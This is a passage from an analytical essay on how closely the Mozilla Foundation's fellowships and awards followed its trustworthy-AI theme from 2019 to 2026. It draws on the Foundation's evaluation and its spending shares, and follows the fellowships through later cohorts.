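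Kingaby easily meets the test. Her report, *AI & Advertising: A Consumer Perspective*, identified seven threats to consumers from AI-powered ads. According to the Mozilla Foundation, she found patents for using home televisions to collect data about people's faces and target ads at them. Ruhaak and Lemos de Souza also worked on systems that ordinary internet users encounter. Lapenta, who worked on financial technology, is a borderline case because only Mozilla's later definition of consumer technology included lending. Counting Lapenta, four of the ten fit.

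Molnar's project did not fit the limits Surman had set in an April 2019 post, which listed facial recognition by immigration authorities among the issues Mozilla would leave to others. Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, had co-written a report on automated decisions in Canada's immigration system, and at EDRi she studied how governments use technology on migrants. The final selection came about four months after Surman's post, so the Foundation either made an exception for Molnar or did not apply the limits to fellows.

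Linh's project was also mostly about the state. Linh built Atlas Lab with Jonathan McCully, another fellow and a legal adviser at the Digital Freedom Fund. The site teaches lawyers how automated systems work without requiring them to read code. Linh's examples were algorithms that help decide how long someone stays in jail, whether a parent is fit to care for a child, and who can get welfare.

The remaining projects did not match the goal, for different reasons. Leufer worked on AI in general rather than consumer technology in particular. Bevensee and Mortada worked on social media, which is consumer technology, but AI was not their main subject. Winger-Bearskin drew on the Iroquois Great Law of Peace to think about ethics in software, although MIT had asked for a technologist to work on deepfakes and other synthetic media.

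Four out of ten is a modest result for a plan to focus "heavily" on one area. The Foundation's choices may still have been reasonable, because automated mistakes do some of the most damage when they lead to jail or deportation, and the hosts knew their fields better than Mozilla did. The Foundation also claimed less in public than Surman had planned. It described the partner organizations as "aligned" with trustworthy AI, and most of them did have some interest in the subject.

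### From a data trust to the Data Futures Lab

Ruhaak's fellowship is a good test of the theory of change because Surman had used data trusts to explain it in August 2019, before Ruhaak started. A single user has little power to negotiate with a large platform over data, but a trustee who manages many people's data can refuse a company's request or set conditions. If this works, people gain some agency over the systems that depend on their data.

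AlgorithmWatch proposed a Data Donation Platform to address a related problem, researchers' difficulty in examining complex automated systems from the outside. Users would install a browser plugin and choose which research projects received their data, for example from their social media accounts. The platform would need rules on who could use the data and how to keep it safe, and Ruhaak knew about such rules. She had been a consultant for the Open Data Institute and had a background in software development.

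The theory of change links this project to the final goal in two ways. In the first, the platform gives researchers evidence about how a recommender system behaves. Regulators use the evidence to inspect the company, enforcement improves, and companies become more accountable. In the second, data trusts become a building block for developers. Entrepreneurs build services that do not depend on collecting everyone's data, early adopters choose those services, and people have more agency.

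Ruhaak could contribute only to the first steps on either route, but she addressed one obvious obstacle, the law. AlgorithmWatch published her work on data trusts in Germany and under the GDPR around the end of 2020, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowship Awards News Dec 2020 Jan 2021*. In that work, she also partly answered Surman's question about what the GDPR could do for AI.

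The clearest effect was on Mozilla itself. In February 2020, Surman and J. Bob Alotta, the Foundation's new vice president, went to London for a workshop on funding data trusts, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2020-02-24* (2020). That year's objectives included the targets for data stewardship. In July, fellows held a roundtable on the "Data Futures (Proto)Lab", according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2020-07-20* (2020).

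The Data Futures Lab launched publicly in early 2021. It aims to connect and fund people building alternatives to the usual ways of controlling data, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowship Awards News Feb 2021 March 2021* (2021). The foundation lists Ruhaak and Whitt among the lab's people. Around the time of the launch, it also announced three awards for data stewardship, including one to Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization.

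Ruhaak probably helped turn an existing interest into a program rather than giving Mozilla the idea, since Surman was already writing about data trusts before Ruhaak's fellowship began. By early 2021, the program had produced a legal study, a lab and some grants. These are reasonable first steps, but a long way from a market where consumers can choose products that leave them in control of their data.

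### Who joined in 2020?

The next large group of fellows worked less on AI than the one before. Ford and Mozilla selected ten Tech and Society fellows to work with civil society organizations in Mexico, Brazil, Kenya, India and the Arab world. The organizers wanted to help these organizations use technology and deal with its effects on social justice. Brian Obilo, a security engineer, joined a Kenyan legal institute to improve the safety of human rights defenders. Shemeer Babu helped SEWA, an Indian organization with 1.7 million members, plan its use of digital tools.

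Only one of the ten descriptions in the Mozilla Foundation's *Introducing Our 10 Newest Mozilla Fellows* is clearly about AI, that of Tarcizio Silva, who studied algorithmic harms to minorities in Brazil. Funding is a better explanation for this than timing. The group came out of a Ford partnership for the Global South, and staff told the evaluators that funders' priorities tended to take precedence over the program's own strategy. Timing might have been an explanation in 2019, but Mozilla had published its draft theory by the time these fellows started.

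In August 2020, Mozilla was preparing to add two fellows outside the cohort, and that autumn it welcomed "Two New Fellows in Trustworthy AI", according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowship and Awards News October 2020* (2020). One was probably Deborah Raji, who studies how to evaluate and audit AI systems and had worked at Google AI and the AI Now Institute. The Org's *Deborah Raji* dates her fellowship from September 2020. The other was probably Sylvie Delacroix, who works on law and ethics and used her fellowship to study the design of computer systems for morally difficult situations. She later joined the Data Futures Lab.

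In 2020, Pollicy, the Ugandan organization Neema Iyer founded, released "Choose Your Own Fake News" with a Mozilla award for creative media. The Mozilla Foundation's *Senior Fellows* lists her as a senior fellow in trustworthy AI for 2022, with a project on online violence against women in Africa.

### Who ran the program?

The program lacked a permanent leader for much of this period. The vice president's post was vacant in January 2019, when the Foundation was planning its first year of work on AI. Angela Plohman, another executive, supported the team with three directors while the Foundation looked for a replacement, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2019-01-28* (2019). The post was still vacant when the Foundation chose the hosts and the fellows.

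The evaluators found that the program had no vice president and no director for about 40 percent of the period they studied, or nearly two years between the start of 2016 and the middle of 2020. That probably includes months when only one post was empty, because the new vice president arrived well before the new director.

Alotta, who had run the Astraea Lesbian Foundation for Justice, joined as vice president of Global Programs in November 2019 (Byrd and Rankin, *Management Response*, 2021; Mozilla Foundation, *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2019-11-11*, 2019). She recruited Hanan Elmasu, a human rights lawyer with experience in philanthropy, as director of Fellowships and Awards. Elmasu arrived in August 2020 (Mozilla Foundation, *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2020-08-10*, 2020), after the 2019–2020 fellowships had ended.

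Program officers had to turn a theme chosen by executives into decisions about individual fellows. They often looked after 10 to 15 people each and were unsure how their programs fitted the Foundation's larger goals. Executives sometimes asked for particular senior fellows without explaining why, so staff could not tell whether an appointment marked a new direction or was a one-off. When the evaluators asked staff what the program was for, they got various answers about internet health, leadership and activism, and none of the seven answers they quote mentions AI.

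Alotta and Elmasu began to connect the program to the theory of change. They wanted to treat all fellows as one cohort, whatever kind of fellowship they held, and to examine how each fellow's work related to the theory. Alotta described the earlier years as "a tech company figuring out how to be a foundation". She and Elmasu commissioned the evaluation to find out what those years had achieved and to test the changes they were already making.

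## Did the money and the projects follow the theme?

The most direct evidence is the evaluation that Alotta and Elmasu commissioned. It covers the fellowships and awards from the start of 2016 to mid-2020, and the Foundation published it on October 4, 2021. The Foundation says Simply Secure, a design research organization now called Superbloom, produced most of it. Kenrya Rankin and Ayana Byrd, consultants Mozilla brought in that summer, added the history of the program and an "impact narrative", which contains the spending figures.

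### How the evaluators worked

Simply Secure read the Foundation's strategy documents, spreadsheets and applications, then held interviews and ran three surveys in early 2021. Byrd and Rankin count 52 anonymous interviews. The Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluation Process* (2021) gives 47, but the groups it lists add up to 52: 22 current and former fellows and awardees, 15 people from the Foundation and the Corporation, and 15 funders and others in the field. Some people may have belonged to two groups, which would explain the difference. The surveys received 84 responses, including 62 from participants and only 7 from host organizations.

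The interviewees included 18 fellows and 5 awardees, so the interviews are a better guide to the fellowships than to the awards, although the spending figures combine the two. About two thirds of the interviewees were in North America.

The evaluators had ties to the fellowships. The Ford Foundation, which helped fund the fellowships, also paid for the evaluation through a grant. Superbloom had worked with Mozilla before, and its executive director had mentored a Mozilla fellow. These ties are a reason to be more careful with the evaluation's praise than with its plentiful criticism.

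### From 35 to 63 percent

The evaluation shows how much fellowship and award money went to work that advanced the AI goal "in some way", excluding projects connected to sponsorship funding. The amounts and shares below come from the Mozilla Foundation, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Year | Spending that advanced the AI goal | Share of total | Implied total | Implied spending on other work |
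|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $3,448,954 | 35% | about $9.9 million | about $6.4 million |
| 2020 | $4,482,477 | 63% | about $7.1 million | about $2.6 million |
| 2021 | $1,640,120 | 66% | about $2.5 million | about $0.8 million |

The figures for 2021 add little, because the Foundation published them in October and they cannot cover the whole year.

Between 2019 and 2020, spending on AI rose by about $1 million, or 30 percent, while spending on everything else fell by almost 60 percent. Total spending fell by about $2.7 million. If it had stayed at $9.9 million, AI's share in 2020 would have been about 45 percent instead of 63 percent.

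The figures do not show why spending on other subjects fell. If the Foundation turned projects down because they did not fit the theme, the drop would be a sign that the theme was guiding decisions. If outside grants for other subjects ran out, AI's share would have risen without anyone choosing it. Two years is also a short period for judging a program small enough that one large award can noticeably change the total.

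The Foundation's 60 percent target applied to all of its movement building, including campaigns. Fellowships and awards fell short of 60 percent in 2019 and reached it in 2020, but the Foundation as a whole could still have met the target in 2019 if other teams had a much higher share. For example, if fellowships and awards accounted for half of the resources, the other half would have needed to be 85 percent about AI. The fellowship program also had less time to adjust than a campaign team, because the Foundation had chosen its 2018–2019 fellows before it chose AI.

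### Why was AI only 21 percent by another measure?

The Mozilla Foundation also sorted the spending by primary issue area. By that measure, trustworthy AI's share rose from nothing in 2015 to 21 percent in 2020, its highest to date but only a third of the 63 percent.

The numbers differ because the Foundation classified the work in two ways. A project counted toward the 63 percent if it advanced the AI goal at all, whatever else it did. For the 21 percent, the Foundation gave each program a single label from a list of internet health issues, which also included digital inclusion and open innovation. A fellowship on data trusts, for example, could be labeled as privacy work and still count toward the AI goal.

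The 21 percent figure understates how much of the work was relevant. Mozilla's definition of trustworthy AI includes privacy and accountability, so a project on what smart speakers do with people's recordings would fit the theme under either label. But the 63 percent figure probably overstates the theme's effect, because the theory of change has sixteen short-term outcomes and a lot of Mozilla's older work fits at least one of them.

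The Responsible Computer Science Challenge, the program to bring ethics into undergraduate courses, is a good example. In its impact narrative, the Mozilla Foundation acknowledges that the challenge came before the 2019 theory of change, so the theory cannot have been the reason for starting it. The foundation still calls the challenge "in perfect alignment" with the theory, which is reasonable, since one of the theory's outcomes is that employers seek staff with training in trustworthy AI.

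Seven of the ten Open Web fellows of 2019–2020 fit the theme by a loose standard, but only four fit it by a strict one.

The largest change in the issue areas was a shift away from digital inclusion, which began in 2016, before the AI goal existed. Digital inclusion's share of the money fell from 42 percent before 2016 to 17 percent in 2020. Older interests also remained strong. In 2020, when the Foundation began recording which movements its projects connected with, the top three were open science, open source and human rights.

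### What did people think the program was for?

Staff did not mention AI when they described the program, which is surprising because Simply Secure interviewed them only weeks after Mozilla released the final white paper. The Mozilla Foundation's *Internal Mozilla Structures and Strategy* also records that staff disagreed about who the ideal fellow was, how broad a program should be, and whether the fellowships were a means to change or the end goal. One said that awards went to "scrappier, more novice actors" and fellowships, especially senior ones, to "shiny objects". Part of the confusion may have arisen because the evaluators asked about a five-year period and interviewed former staff, who may have left before the Foundation chose AI.

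Funders' priorities tended to come first because the Foundation relied on outside grants for particular projects, budgeted for each program separately, and had no funding to develop a strategy across programs. Some funders said they usually brought ideas to the Foundation, and wondered why it did not bring more ideas to them. The Foundation could therefore choose AI as its main issue and still spend years running programs based on its funders' priorities.

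Long awards made this worse. The Mozilla Foundation said that by the time some projects ended, their promised results no longer matched its mission.

When their work did fit Mozilla's strategy, fellows and awardees saw this as "magic" rather than intention, and some thought Mozilla just funded what it "liked". They could describe changes in strategy only vaguely. One staff member pointed out that it is hard to keep a constant strategy while always trying to be on the cutting edge. That is fair, but Mozilla adopted an impact goal in order to keep a steady focus.

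### Did the funding have any effect?

The evaluation concludes that the choice of projects "does in fact advance the impact goal". Its evidence is the spending figures, which show only that the Mozilla Foundation paid for relevant work. The Foundation's published verdict on what the work achieved was "too soon to tell". The goal dated only from 2019, and the effects of a fellowship can take years to appear.

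More time alone would not have let the evaluators measure the program's impact, because the Foundation had no standard final report for fellows and awardees, changed its application questions almost every year, and kept its records in different places, with large gaps. Staff were also wary of collecting data about people over long periods because of Mozilla's commitment to privacy. Even with perfect records, the evaluators would have struggled to separate Mozilla's contribution from that of everyone else working on the same problems.

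The account of the fellowships' impact therefore relies on examples. The most striking is that of Paola Villareal, who worked with the American Civil Liberties Union in Boston as an Open Web fellow in 2015. She mapped arrests to show how police treated Black and Brown neighborhoods, and the Mozilla Foundation credits this work with helping lawyers reverse the convictions of 22,000 people. Amnesty International, which hosted another fellow that year, later created a technology division that focuses on AI.

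Every project the narrative profiles at length started in 2018 or earlier, before the Foundation had worked out what it wanted to change about AI. These projects are good evidence that the program could do valuable work, some of it on AI, without the theme, but they don't help in judging whether the theme improved the program.

Some staff told the evaluators that using the theory of change to decide what to fund "could represent a course correction", if the Foundation applied it intentionally. Byrd and Rankin (2021) similarly concluded in *Executive Summary* that the program had less impact than it could have because nobody had made clear how its design and the theory of change fit together.

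*Key Opportunities* (Byrd and Rankin, 2021) describes a more intentional approach, in which the Foundation would pick an outcome from the theory, raise money for it, tell applicants about it in advance, and then select people who could achieve it. In 2019 the Foundation had done almost the reverse, choosing hosts and fellows before it had finished the theory. The new order would also make results easier to measure, because everyone would know from the start what a project was supposed to change.

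This approach probably suits awards better than fellowships. One staff member could easily imagine a call for awards aimed at a single outcome, and in 2020 Mozilla's open source awards program set up a fund for projects responding to COVID-19 in only six weeks. Fellows usually had ten months and often had to meet a host's needs as well.

### A narrower theme, 2021–2023

The Mozilla Foundation had begun to narrow the theme before Simply Secure finished its draft. For 2021, it set three priorities: testing ways to make AI more transparent, supporting people who work to reduce bias, and developing fairer ways to govern data. It drew up a three-year plan for each and linked them to short-term outcomes in the theory of change. These priorities were a more realistic basis for choosing projects than sixteen outcomes.

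The fellowships followed the theme most closely in 2022, when the Mozilla Foundation appointed six Senior Fellows in Trustworthy AI for terms of up to two years. The longer terms also dealt with a complaint in the evaluation that fellowships were too short for people to achieve what they wanted.

Five of the six projects match one of the three priorities. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, planned to audit widely used datasets, and Apryl Williams planned to study racial bias in the algorithms of dating platforms. Amber Sinha and Bogdana Rakova worked on transparency. When the Foundation first announced Neema Iyer's project, it was about how organizations can pool data and look after it. Lori Regattieri's project, on AI and the climate crisis, is harder to match to a priority.

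This is a much closer match than in 2019–2020, but it was also easier to achieve. The Foundation was recruiting six senior people for a fellowship named after the theme, whereas the Open Web fellows also had to suit Ford and ten host organizations.

By late 2023, the Foundation was advising other funders. *Trustworthy AI Funding Principles* (Alotta, Byrd and colleagues, 2023) put Mozilla's spending on philanthropy and advocacy related to trustworthy AI at about $20 million a year. That figure covers more kinds of work than the $4.5 million for 2020, so the difference does not show that spending on fellowships and awards had grown by that much.

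In a more recent example, the research group AI Forensics used money from Mozilla to build a tool that tracks which content TikTok suppresses. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the group found that TikTok had blocked international content for all its users in Russia. According to the group's co-director, TikTok acknowledged this only when journalists started asking. This is roughly the process described in the theory of change, in which outsiders obtain evidence and a company has to respond. But an acknowledgment is a weak form of accountability compared with the real penalties required under the theory.

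In one of the ten principles, Alotta and colleagues advise funders to assume that AI affects whatever social issue they already support, because "there is always an intersection with AI". This is useful advice for a housing or climate funder that has never thought about AI, but a foundation that takes it literally can count every grant as an AI grant. A figure like 63 percent is then weak evidence of a focused program.

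### Layoffs and a broader fellowship, 2024–2026

In November 2024 the Foundation announced that it was cutting 30 percent of its staff. Engadget reported that executive director Nabiha Syed had told employees in an email that the advocacy and global programs divisions would close. Silicon Republic's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (2024) quoted a spokesperson as saying that advocacy was still "a central tenet" of the Foundation's work.

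The fellowships were part of global programs, as It's FOSS's *Mozilla Boots Staff Yet Again, Advocacy Unit Shut Down* noted, but they continued after the layoffs. In December, the Mozilla Foundation said it was exploring how to "strengthen and streamline" them. The loss of the advocacy division still mattered because the theory of change depends on public pressure as well as research. The advocacy team had, for instance, campaigned on facial recognition around *Stealing Ur Feelings*, a film funded by a Mozilla award.

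The Ford Foundation remained an important funder. Its *Core Support for the Mozilla Fellowships Program* describes a $3 million grant, approved in September 2025 and running until July 2028. Core support should leave Mozilla freer to set its own direction than the project grants that the evaluators criticized. But Ford's stated purpose is to build up a field of public interest technologists who work in civil society for an open and equitable internet, and that work need not involve AI.

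That description also fits the recent fellows fairly well. The Mozilla Foundation's *Tech + Society Fellowship* describes the 2024–2026 group as working "at the intersection of technology and social justice". The foundation's *Supporting tech's next leaders* also lists one of them, the Brazilian activist and researcher Thiane Neves Barros, among its eleven fellows for 2025.

AI remained more prominent in the awards. In November 2025, the Mozilla Foundation (2025) announced a $1 million program for AI tools that help reverse democratic decline. Ten projects would receive $50,000 each, and two of those would each receive a further $250,000.

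The Mozilla Foundation's *2026 Mozilla Fellows Request for Nominations* offered up to ten fellowships, with appointments due in June 2026. Fellows at host organizations would receive $100,000, including a project budget, and independent fellows would receive $125,000. Auditing AI systems was one of six focus areas, alongside privacy, climate justice, creators' rights, community control of data and AI, and open infrastructure. People whose work fit none of the six could also apply.

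The call does not use the phrase "trustworthy AI", and the Foundation has archived that strategy on its wiki. Of the seven host organizations for 2026, only Baraza Media Lab in Kenya wanted a fellow mainly to study the effects of AI, in its case on African journalism and storytelling. Another, the Unitary Foundation, wanted someone to build open source tools for quantum computers.
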